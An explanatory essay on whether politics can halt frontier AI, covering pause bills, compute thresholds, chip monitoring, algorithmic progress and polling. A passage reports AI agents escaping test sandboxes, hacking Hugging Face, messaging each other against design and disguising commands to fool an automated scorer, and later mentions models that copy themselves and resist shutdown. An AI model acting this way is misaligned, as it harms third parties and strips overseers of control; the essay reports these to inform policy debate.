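# Whether democratic politics can halt frontier AI development, and what would follow if it failed

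## What halting frontier AI means and the case for doing it through politics

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A few companies do most of this work, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. They train each new model by running specialised chips in large data centres for weeks or months, gradually adjusting the model until it performs well. Each answer from the finished model takes only a tiny fraction of the computing used to train it. Since 2023 a growing number of researchers, campaigners and politicians have asked governments to stop the training of more capable models, either temporarily or permanently.

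Neither the United States nor China, where the leading developers work, has agreed to a halt. The Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and that six technology executives signed a voluntary accord with him in September 2026. That policy can still be changed lawfully. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs who promise to investigate AI companies.

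### What each measure would do to one training run

A halt is an enforced stop to training more capable frontier systems, though people can keep using existing ones. A pause is a halt that ends once a stated condition is met, such as the adoption of safety rules. A slowdown lets training continue, but at a lower rate or with more checks. A ban on superintelligence forbids only AI that exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Campaigners use these words loosely. PauseAI, for example, says in its *Theory of Change* that it wants to "halt" frontier development worldwide "until we know how to do it safely and under democratic control", which is a pause.

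Suppose a company sells one model and plans to start training a much larger one in the spring. Under a slowdown, the company would still train it, but perhaps in the autumn, after outside auditors had examined the plan. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the heads of several leading developers called for a slower pace in September 2026.

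A pause stops a training run until a set condition is met, and it can also restrict other work. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which combines a pause with a permanent ban. The pause would cover systems whose training takes at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a threshold the government would revise every year, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules, a company could not train a model above the threshold, modify or fine-tune one it already had, or release a finished one it had been holding back. Its customers would notice little at first. "No one is coming to take away your ChatGPT," Casar said when the sponsors presented the bill, according to Scripps News' *Sanders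 unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*.

A halt with no condition attached lasts until lawmakers change their minds. Some researchers would rather set its length in advance and enforce it through hardware. In Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday of the University of California, Berkeley, describe a stop of about ten years during which manufacturers would make only chips that run existing models and are impractical for training new ones. The company in the example would then lack the means to train new models, even if it wanted to.

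A ban on superintelligence alone is the hardest to apply, because it allows the company's training run if the resulting model will fall short of the forbidden level, and nobody can be sure of that beforehand. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their bill, defines a system as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" people across a broad range of tasks, whereas The Standard describes the House text as covering AI that surpasses people across most fields. A model could match people at many things years before it surpassed them at most, so the choice of verb might decide whether the run is legal. Casar also says that the bill forbids "AI building AI", so a successor that the company meant to use in designing later models might be illegal on that ground alone.

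### Reasons for and against a halt

In an essay written in his own name, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, argues for what he calls "capability restraint" on the grounds that making AI systems safe takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to learn how to control the next stage's systems, they will eventually build systems that nobody can control, and humanity could lose its power over events or die out. Opponents can deny that such scenarios are realistic, but Carlsmith thinks those who accept that some are, and still reject restraint, are in effect planning to die if they occur.

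Nobody knows how likely this is. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, the Associated Press reports. A figure like that is a personal judgement, since there are no past superintelligences to base it on, but it shows that people building the systems are also concerned about the risk.

In September 2026 a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control in more practical terms, as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. Something close to this had happened two months earlier, while OpenAI was testing the cyberattack skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. Between 11 and 13 July the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform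 where developers store and share AI models. OpenAI detected unusual activity only on 19 July, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research later estimated that about 700 agents had joined the attack. METR also found that 1,206 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One*. Some agents disguised the commands they were running, though the investigators concluded that they were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer, not a person.

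Anthropic later found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during tests. In November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the company had told investigators about more than 80 losses of control during testing but had publicly reported 27. In one alleged episode, on 20 September, an agent escaped during a training run after OpenAI had tightened its security. OpenAI allegedly detected the escape within minutes, but the run continued for two hours before human reviewers stepped in. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* cautions that 80 losses of control do not mean 80 successful attacks, and that no court has tested the allegations.

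Some observers blame the incidents on developers' poor safety practices rather than on rogue AI. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, dismisses "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems" and blames a company culture that puts growth before safety, in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A security specialist notes in TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed* that in some of the tests, staff had told the models they were inside a simulation while configuration errors left a route to the internet open. If faulty containment explains the incidents, better containment might prevent the next ones, and a halt would go further than necessary. The incidents show that leading developers could not keep present-day agents inside a test and sometimes took days to notice, but they do not show an AI system seeking power over people. People still disagree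 about whether far stronger agents, which do not exist yet, would threaten human survival.

Some opponents of a halt reject the danger outright. WLRN reports that Trump called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and wondered when the leaders of an industry had ever before asked for regulation that could bankrupt them. Others accept some danger but object to the drawbacks of a halt, starting with the delay to AI's benefits. Carlsmith discusses a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who assumes that safe superintelligence would greatly lengthen human life. On that assumption, people whom the technology would have saved die during every year of delay. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. For people now alive, then, another year's delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by roughly 0.75 percentage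 points. Carlsmith does the same calculation for civilisation as a whole, using a guess of 0.1 per cent a year for the risk of other disasters that could end it, such as engineered pandemics. On that basis, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points.

The result depends much more on how fast the risk falls than on its starting level. Bostrom, who uses a higher death rate, concludes that people alive today would benefit from a delay of a few years at most, even if the initial risk were 99 per cent. Carlsmith gives more weight to future generations and thinks that safety research could easily beat the required rate "maybe not for decades, but at least for years". The calculation supports a pause filled with useful safety work much more strongly than a halt during which nobody learns anything, or one that ends only when someone can prove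 that AI is safe.

Carlsmith's greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power. A national regulator can permit or halt AI development without building any AI itself, much as the American aviation authority certifies aircraft that others make. No such neutral body exists between countries, so enforcement might fall to a single international project or to one dominant state. The other standing objection is that a country that stops alone may lose the lead to a less scrupulous rival. The campaign group Irreplaceable models its call to halt all frontier development on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Rothman (2026), in *Why AI Doomers Look to the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, responds by quoting the columnist Charles Krauthammer, who called the freeze "an idea of unmatched strategic vacuity".

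### Why go through politics

One reason to impose a halt by law is that a law binds every company in the country on the same day. If one company stops by itself, its competitors carry on. "If only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI will take the lead," a former software engineer told AFP at a rally outside OpenAI's offices in November 2026, in a report enikos.gr published in Greek as *«Stop The AI Race»*.

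Carlsmith's analysis of a race between two countries also applies to two companies. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if company A builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if company B does, and 10 per cent if both hold back. If A expects B to rush, A does better to rush too, because it would rather win than lose and prefers a 50 per cent risk to a 60 per cent one. If A expects B to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10 per cent to 50, and winning is hardly worth that. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. Each side gains by cooperating as long as it trusts the other to cooperate, and a law can supply that trust. Carlsmith also considers the possibility that one player does not believe in the danger and will rush whatever the others do. Assuring that player that the others will hold back would not stop it. Compulsion might, but companies have no lawful way to compel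 one another.

The claim does not extend beyond national borders. The findings of S. 4214, a bill before the U.S. Congress, include Amodei's statement that he would be "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did so too, but an American statute cannot meet that condition.

Consent is another reason to prefer legislation. A March 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months said that decisions about such powerful technology "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of another bill. The same principle applies equally to unelected activists. But a vote in one country gives only partial consent. Billions of people who have no say in American elections would bear the risk if AI threatens extinction, and they would also lose from an American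 halt if the benefits are as large as Bostrom supposes.

Lawmakers can also correct a law by moving a threshold, allowing harmless uses or ending a pause that has served its purpose. Carlsmith wants restraint to work this way, as a series of decisions on whether each next stage is safe enough, and he doubts that a single stop of several decades would last. But a later majority can also repeal a good law, and the ability to learn from mistakes counts for less if the first serious one causes a catastrophe that no later law can undo.

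Lastly, courts and inspectors can enforce a law. The Sanders and Casar bill would require companies to get a federal charter and open their systems, staff and facilities to regulators. Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The FRONTIER Act, a rival proposal from members of both parties, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's development work in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN. Neither proposal is law yet, so California's lawsuit is a fair sample of what existing law can do. If the complaint is accurate, the state's investigators learned of some 50 losses of control that the public had not heard about and that a petition or boycott was unlikely to reveal. But the fines could be small. California seeks $2,500 from each of two defendants for every violation, so if a judge counted each of 80 incidents once, each defendant would owe $200,000.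 The state also wants an injunction, which could have a much greater effect than the fines but would still come months after the events.

All of this assumes that legislatures decide tolerably well, which is open to doubt. In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht agrees that states have the power to shape superintelligence or to decide against pursuing it. He fears that they will use this power badly, because by the time the subject dominates politics, AI may have put many people out of work and set countries against one another. Voters and lawmakers would then be open to drastic measures, whether wise or disastrous. There was a small early sign of this in November 2026, after outages at Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin passed on a contact's belief that superintelligence might be responsible, although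 he was 98 per cent certain that nobody had attacked the systems. IBTimes UK reports that the causes were a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

Capture is the opposite danger, in which officials serve the industry they ought to oversee. Lau and colleagues report that when Jensen Huang resigned as head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026, Trump lobbied the company's board directly and Huang was back within 11 days. A government this close to a supplier of AI chips may not oversee the industry impartially.

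These are serious objections to the quality of political decisions, but they are weaker reasons to let someone else decide. Executives have fortunes at stake. A small group that acts outside the law can be just as ill-informed as a majority, and nobody can vote it out, sue it for its records or make it hear the other side.

### From lawful disruption to force

Some people will conclude that politics is too slow and consider stronger means. The mildest of these is lawful disruption, which is still part of ordinary politics. Irreplaceable called for a walkout across the United States on 20 October 2026, and its *National Walkout to Freeze AI* lists National Nurses United and Public Citizen among the partners. Hundreds of people marched through London in November to demand a pause, according to Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI*.

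Civil disobedience goes a step further. People break a law openly and without violence to change law or policy, for instance by blocking a company's entrance and waiting for arrest. Sabotage damages or disables property, usually in secret. Violence injures or threatens people. The most extreme options are exceptional measures by states, such as emergency powers that bypass the legislature, or cyberattacks and military strikes on another country's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors hope that the threat of mutual sabotage would keep states from reckless development. Carlsmith finds their proposal dangerously unstable and warns that such attacks could set off a war between great powers.

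The order is only a rough guide to severity, since a state may have legal authority for a strike that kills more people than any saboteur would. Strong language also doesn't determine where someone falls on the scale. Sanders said in early December 2026 that AI development should be considered a national emergency, but he is asking for an act of Congress.

Whether ordinary politics can produce a halt in time depends on votes, institutions, rival states and the speed of the technology. What would be permissible if politics failed is a separate question, for ethics and law. A person who is frightened enough may confuse the two and reason that because politics won't work and everyone's life is at stake, anything is allowed.

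Even if politics will probably fail, sabotage could make a halt less likely. Carlsmith distinguishes "X is unlikely to work" from a reason to believe that "Y helps more". He is writing about people who choose between campaigning for restraint and doing technical safety research, but the point applies even more strongly to sabotage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that politics has a 5 per cent chance of producing a halt and a campaign of sabotage has a 1 per cent chance of forcing one by itself. If the campaign also turned voters and legislators against the cause and cut the political chance to 2 per cent, the total chance of a halt would fall from 5 per cent to about 3.

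Even a drastic act that made catastrophe less likely would have to be justified to the people it harmed, since their suffering would be certain and the catastrophe is only possible. What counts as "failure" is also disputable. If legislators hear the evidence and reject a halt because they care more about the cures they expect from AI, the advocates of a halt have lost an argument, but it is far from clear that democracy has failed. The advocates may also have lost only their largest demand, and Carlsmith thinks that even limited or temporary restraint could make a real difference to safety.

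A hopeful answer to the first question doesn't settle the second either. Someone who expects Congress to act next year may still defend a peaceful sit-in at a company's door as a way to get Congress to act sooner.

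## What a government would have to control, and why it becomes harder

To enforce a limit like the 10<sup>25</sup> training operations in the Sanders and Casar bill, a government has to know who owns enough chips to exceed it and how they are using them. One of the most detailed plans is the treaty drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that argues for a halt. The United States and China would lead the treaty. Each state would apply the measures at home and let the others check its compliance, so a national law would need much the same measures.

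*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) builds on that draft, which Barnett co-wrote. Its proposal would set a compute threshold, gather AI chips in monitored data centres, track new chips, check whether chips are training models or only running them, and restrict some research.

### The threshold

A compute threshold limits the number of arithmetic operations that a developer may use to train a model. Scher and colleagues would forbid training above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require approval and monitoring for anything between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Their ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which they estimate took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that the four with a fixed ban set it anywhere from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>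 operations. These limits differ by up to a factor of a thousand because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous.

The standard defence of counting operations, given by Heim and Koessler (2024) in *Training Compute Thresholds*, is that the count correlates with a model's capabilities, regulators can obtain it early, and outsiders can verify it. But they recommend it as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) explicitly warns against using such an imperfect proxy to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead, which is how a halt would use it. Sara Hooker, a researcher quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

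A government could instead test models for dangerous abilities, but Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) argue in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that tests cannot detect dangers nobody has thought of. They would use broad tests of ability only to recalibrate the compute threshold whenever a model reached a given score with less computing than before. Tests also come after training, which may be too late. A compute threshold will stop some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, so it seems acceptable for a pause meant to buy time but a poor basis for a permanent rule.

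A developer can also train a model below the threshold and make up the difference by using more computing for each answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that such a model may match one trained above the threshold. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10<sup>24</sup> in one that reasons at length, and no existing threshold regime imposes duties based on the computing used to run a model. But Ord doubts that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times as much computing, and Barnett notes that very heavy use might need large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching.

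Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computing used for the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Scher and colleagues therefore set a separate, lower limit for it.

### What size of cluster an inspector must find

The usual unit in this literature is the H100, a chip made by Nvidia. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) puts the capacity of sixteen H100s at 15,840 trillion operations a second, or about 9.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> each. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second per chip is a reasonable assumption. At that rate, ten thousand chips would perform 4 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second and take 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days, to reach 10<sup>25</sup>.

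With a tenth of the chips, the same run takes ten times as long. The table also describes how such sites look from outside, according to Koopmanschap and Barten.

| H100 chips | Power | View from outside | Time for 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling plant too large for the building | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | 9½ months | 29 days |
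| 100 | 0.1 MW | Fits in a 12-metre container | 8 years | 9½ months |

An inspector who can find only the largest of these sites would catch the month-long run but miss the slower one. Satellites can reliably detect data centres down to roughly 10 megawatts. That figure comes from a study in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study with four small sites is weak evidence of what intelligence agencies can do. Electricity records are of limited help because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine.

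Today's frontier projects are much easier to spot. The largest training runs already drew well over 100 megawatts in 2025 (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, 2025). A government that wanted to stop the leading companies this year would know where to send its inspectors. Everyone else's chips would be harder to find. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the others too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. Those would be enough for a hundred clusters of 10,000 if a single owner had them all, which is unlikely.

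Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored data centre. Sixteen chips would take about five years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, but only 18 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup>, the level at which monitoring begins.

Smuggled chips leave no ordinary paper trail, and armed forces may refuse to let anyone count theirs. A government that expects a halt might stockpile chips. Barnett also worries about distributed training, in which many sites share one training run over a network. Leading companies already do this openly between large data centres.

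MIRI found a gap in its own draft treaty. According to its *Summary* (2026) of its conference papers, a network of clusters too small to need registration could, in a simulation, exceed every existing threshold, though the hardware to exceed the highest would cost billions of dollars. That figure is a rough estimate because the result extrapolates from smaller published experiments. MIRI has since added a memory limit that nearly doubles the cost, and it expects whistleblowers and inspections to expose anyone who still tries. The scheme would need many technicians, so it would be hard to keep secret, though a state that controls its own press and police might hide it for longer than a company could.

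### New chips, and what the chips are doing

New chips are the easiest part to control. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies supply the high-speed memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data centre, and if that failed, the states concerned could stop production. Thieves might still divert chips in transit, but Koopmanschap and Barten think building a secret factory for frontier chips will be infeasible for some years. The United States could not do all of this alone, because most of the factories are abroad.

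Once chips are in a monitored building, inspectors must distinguish training from inference (running finished models). MIRI describes a program that recognises training from a chip's memory use and power consumption, without reading the chip's data. Other researchers propose rerunning a sample of the declared work and comparing the results. A developer could try to disguise training as other work, and Barnett says these methods must advance beyond prototypes before they can withstand a state that wants to cheat.

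If nobody trusts the checks, inspectors can switch the chips off and guard them instead. That works, but it also ends the services people use now. Casar's promise that nobody would lose ChatGPT would therefore depend on unfinished technology if the halt also had to satisfy a suspicious rival.

Al Ramiah and colleagues, one of whom belongs to PauseAI, want to build enforcement into the chips. Their "Compute Pause Button" is a set of controls that governments could tighten when they decided to stop AI development. Chips would have a cap on the operations they could perform, or would need a licence to keep working, and some would work only in fixed groups. A worldwide register would record who owns each chip, and governments would check buyers' identities and limit production and exports.

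They compare the scheme to income tax. The tax code sets the rates, employers withhold tax from wages before anyone can avoid it, and auditors look for people who cheated. Similarly, an agreement would set limits, the chips would block most violations in advance, and inspectors would search for the rest. They admit that neither the political will nor the technical maturity exists yet, and that the hardware controls in particular are not ready to deploy.

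Whoever holds such a button also has power over everyone who uses the chips. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) favour some control of computing but warn that extreme government controls could threaten privacy, leak commercial secrets and concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse their plan, but argue that the present course is worse because as few as one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. This argument won't persuade people who doubt that superintelligence is a serious possibility, because they see little danger that would justify a new system of surveillance.

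### Why the threshold has to fall

Better algorithms and training data let developers reach the same ability with less computing. A fixed computing threshold therefore lets through more capable models every year, and a government that wants to keep blocking the same abilities has to keep lowering the threshold. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

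Suppose a government sets its limit at 10<sup>25</sup> operations because it thinks models above that level are dangerous. If algorithms improve 3-fold a year, it must divide the limit by 9 after two years, which gives 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A developer could then do in a month with 1,100 chips what used to take 10,000. If algorithms improve 60-fold a year, the government must divide the limit by 3,600, which gives 2.8 × 10<sup>21</sup>. Three chips could do that in a month, and sixteen chips, which nobody would have to register under the MIRI draft, could do it in five days. Inspectors would have a harder job than before at the 3-fold rate, and at the 60-fold rate they could not realistically enforce the limit.

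So the rate matters a great deal, but the evidence for it is poor. The lower figure comes from a study of training between 2012 and 2023. The higher one comes from Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which looks at models released from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index of AI ability, Scher estimated how quickly the smallest amount of computing used to reach that score fell. The weighted average was about 60-fold a year, but the median was 16-fold, and estimates for individual scores ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold. After a critic objected that a few inefficient models had inflated the result, Scher reran the analysis without two of them and got 44-fold, with the median unchanged. He expected a 20-fold fall over the following year, with an 80 per cent range from 2-fold to 200-fold.

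Anson Ho, who worked on the earlier 3-fold estimate, reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess is 10-fold, though he says it could easily change. At that rate, the threshold falls to 10<sup>23</sup> in two years, which 100 chips, few enough to fit in one shipping container, could reach in a month.

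The high figures may exaggerate the danger to a halt. Scher measured how fast developers catch up to a level that somebody has already reached. Catching up is easier than getting there first, partly because a strong model can produce training data for a weaker one. A halt is meant to prevent abilities that no model has yet, and a secret project pursuing them would have no stronger model to learn from.

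Small projects may also benefit less from new algorithms. Algorithmic progress made AI training an estimated 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, but *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, could account for less than a 100-fold gain at small scales. Much of the rest seems to appear only in large training runs, which a halt would stop. Epoch AI cautions that this finding extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. If the finding holds, a halt would slow the algorithmic progress that threatens to undermine it. Automated research could speed that progress up again if AI systems learned to improve algorithms without people.

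Even if progress were as slow as 3-fold a year, after ten years a government would have to lower the threshold by a factor of about 59,000, and a single H100 could reach the new limit in five days. Lowering the threshold could sustain a pause of a year or two, but it would not be enough for the ten-year stop that Fithian and Holliday have in mind. This is why Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research, which they call "controversial and normally a bad idea". They would forbid work that makes general-purpose models more capable or helps people evade inspection, but would not restrict narrow uses such as self-driving cars.

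They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for officials to interview regularly. Inspectors could also review training code, and a whistleblower might report a secret project. But researchers can move to a country that doesn't cooperate, or join a classified programme at home, and interviews are no use if AI systems do the research. Officials would also find it hard to separate general from narrow research, and in doing so they would be deciding what scientists may study.

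### How governments could lose the option

Barnett asks whether governments could still carry out a halt if they decided on one in some later year. He lists 15 developments that might prevent this, sorted into four groups, and rates how hard each development would be to reverse.

| Group | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Developers defeat the monitoring of chips | Governments cannot track existing chips; they cannot track new ones | |
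| Training threshold | | Distributed training spreads; limits on research fail | Algorithms keep improving; new methods or longer computing at the time of use defeat thresholds |
| Dangerous models | | | A developer trains one; its weights get out; a model that can survive without people gets loose |
| Politics | AI companies gain influence; states refuse inspections; nobody deters violations | Society depends on AI or wants more of it; world power shifts | |

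Training a dangerous model is the central development in the scheme. Eight of the other 14 could lead directly to it, and it could lead to the release of that model or of one that acts on its own. For a model that can copy itself between computers and resist shutdown, Barnett mentions remedies as extreme as electromagnetic pulses from high-altitude explosions, but doubts that even those would be enough.

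The strongest part of the paper is his argument that a company could delete every copy of a model it had and still be unable to prove it. A trained model is a set of numbers called weights, which for the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Training spreads many copies of the weights across the hardware, and developers save more along the way in case something goes wrong. Even with a tamper-proof log of the whole process, someone with physical access might extract the weights from the chips, and nobody has better access than the developer. Inspectors would therefore have to watch every cluster that might run the model, a far larger job than watching the few that could train it.

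The problem is somewhat milder for a national halt than Barnett suggests. A government that can search offices, question staff under oath and prosecute liars may accept less than proof, whereas a rival state probably won't.

The rest of the analysis needs more caution because Barnett works at MIRI, as does Scher, whose catch-up estimate supplies the alarming end of the range. MIRI has long wanted a halt, and the claims that enforcement is feasible now and that it may soon not be both support acting immediately. That doesn't make them wrong. Sastry and colleagues had already named algorithmic and hardware progress as limits on the control of computing in 2024, and Koopmanschap and Barten also expect that hidden clusters will become too small to find. There is broad agreement that enforcement will become harder, but very little on how quickly.

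The ratings are Barnett's judgements, and he gives no probabilities or scoring method. A rating of "almost impossible to reverse" doesn't measure how likely a development is or how much harm it would do. Some ratings are easy to accept, since nobody can withdraw an algorithm that thousands of people have read. Others are less convincing. He counts letting a model compute for longer when it is used among the almost irreversible developments, yet he also says that this may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

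Much also depends on how Barnett defines a dangerous model. His definition covers systems that could cause a catastrophe themselves, substantially help to build one that could, or be modified to do either. He assumes that no existing model qualifies, so his plan lets people keep using them. If he is mistaken, a halt would already be harder, because governments would have to monitor the use of models too.

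### Points of no return

A point of no return is the moment after which governments could no longer impose a halt even if they wanted to. Barnett concludes that nobody can say where it lies. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips are too many, can't predict a model's abilities before training it, and can't yet measure whether a given system could set off dangerous development by itself. "We may only know once we have passed a threshold," he writes. He recommends acting early by locating chips, keeping the supply chain concentrated, developing monitoring, requiring companies to report what their models can do, and talking to China.

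None of these measures is a halt, and people who oppose one could still support some of them as a precaution. He describes the drawbacks as relatively small, but they aren't negligible. For example, he would restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer them towards renting from large cloud companies, which would make scientists and start-ups more dependent on some of the firms that a halt is supposed to restrain.

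The lack of a warning sign also weakens any claim that the moment is close. Someone who says governments have six months left has no better evidence than someone who says they have ten years. Most of the 15 developments may make control harder gradually rather than at a single point. In the calculations above, inspectors go from having to find 10,000 chips to having to find 1,100 or 100, and each step requires more searches and more intrusion into ordinary businesses. Only a few events, such as the publication of a dangerous model's weights, would happen on a particular day.

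Governments can at least measure the gradual changes that make a halt harder to enforce. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations by the end of 2028, with the number growing faster each year. A regulator could track that count, along with the number of chips that have no known owner and the least computing needed to reach a given test score. These figures would show whether enforcement was becoming harder, and how quickly, but they would not reveal the point of no return.

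## Public opinion, campaigns and election money

Chip registers, inspections and falling thresholds need laws, and elected politicians will pass such laws only if they expect voters to reward or at least not punish them. Concern about AI turns into political pressure in stages. People must first worry about AI, then care enough for it to affect their vote. Campaigners must turn that worry into a demand, candidates must adopt it, and the winners must make room for it on the legislative agenda. In the United States, public worry is much further along than the later stages.

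### What people say they want

Most Americans have wanted slower AI development for more than three years, but Congress has not limited the training of any model. In July 2023, a YouGov poll of 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, found that 72 per cent preferred to slow AI development down and 8 per cent to speed it up (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023). In September 2026, a poll of adults by the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC found that 64 per cent thought the pace of AI development was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

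About three-quarters of Democrats in the AP-NORC poll said "too fast", but only about half of Republicans did. The parties had looked closer a few months earlier in a YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist, conducted between 29 May and 1 June, in which 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Some Republicans may have followed Trump, who argues that a slowdown would help China, but comparing two firms' polls can't establish that.

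Regulating AI is even more popular than slowing its development. In September 2025 Gallup found that 80 per cent of adults wanted to keep safety and data-security rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" (reported in Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, 65 per cent answered "too little" (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*).

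Someone can give the cautious answer to all of these questions and still oppose a halt. Two polls from September 2026 addressed a halt more directly, and their results seem at first to contradict each other. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders and Casar proposal to pause advanced AI development temporarily and ban superintelligence permanently. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68 per cent supported it and 25 per cent opposed it, with 63 per cent of Republicans in favour. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between 16 and 18 September and found that very few wanted AI stopped completely. Most thought the country needed AI to compete, and many hoped for medical discoveries, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

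Both results can be right, because the first proposal is a pause with a purpose and an end, while a complete stop sounds permanent and people may take it to include the products they already use. An open-ended halt on training that leaves existing systems running lies between the two, and neither poll measured support for it. The Sanders and Casar proposal was also only about a week old, so many respondents probably first heard of it from the pollster and had not yet heard its opponents.

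How a poll question presents China matters just as much. Most people in the CBS poll said that the United States must develop AI faster than China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that when Fox News made registered voters choose in December 2025, 8 in 10 preferred a careful approach and 2 in 10 preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. In a September 2023 YouGov poll of 1,118 Americans, majorities rejected all five versions of the "better us than China" argument, and 63 per cent said that regulation should actively prevent superintelligence (Vox, *AI that's smarter than humans?*). People seem to want the United States to stay ahead of China and also to develop AI slowly, so campaigns for and against a halt can each find a poll to quote.

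They also worry about different things from the researchers who want a halt. In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems and 65 per cent of many jobs disappearing. Only 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The main argument for a halt starts from the risk of extinction. A third of the public is a large share for such a belief, but it was the least widely shared fear in the poll.

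### How much AI affects votes

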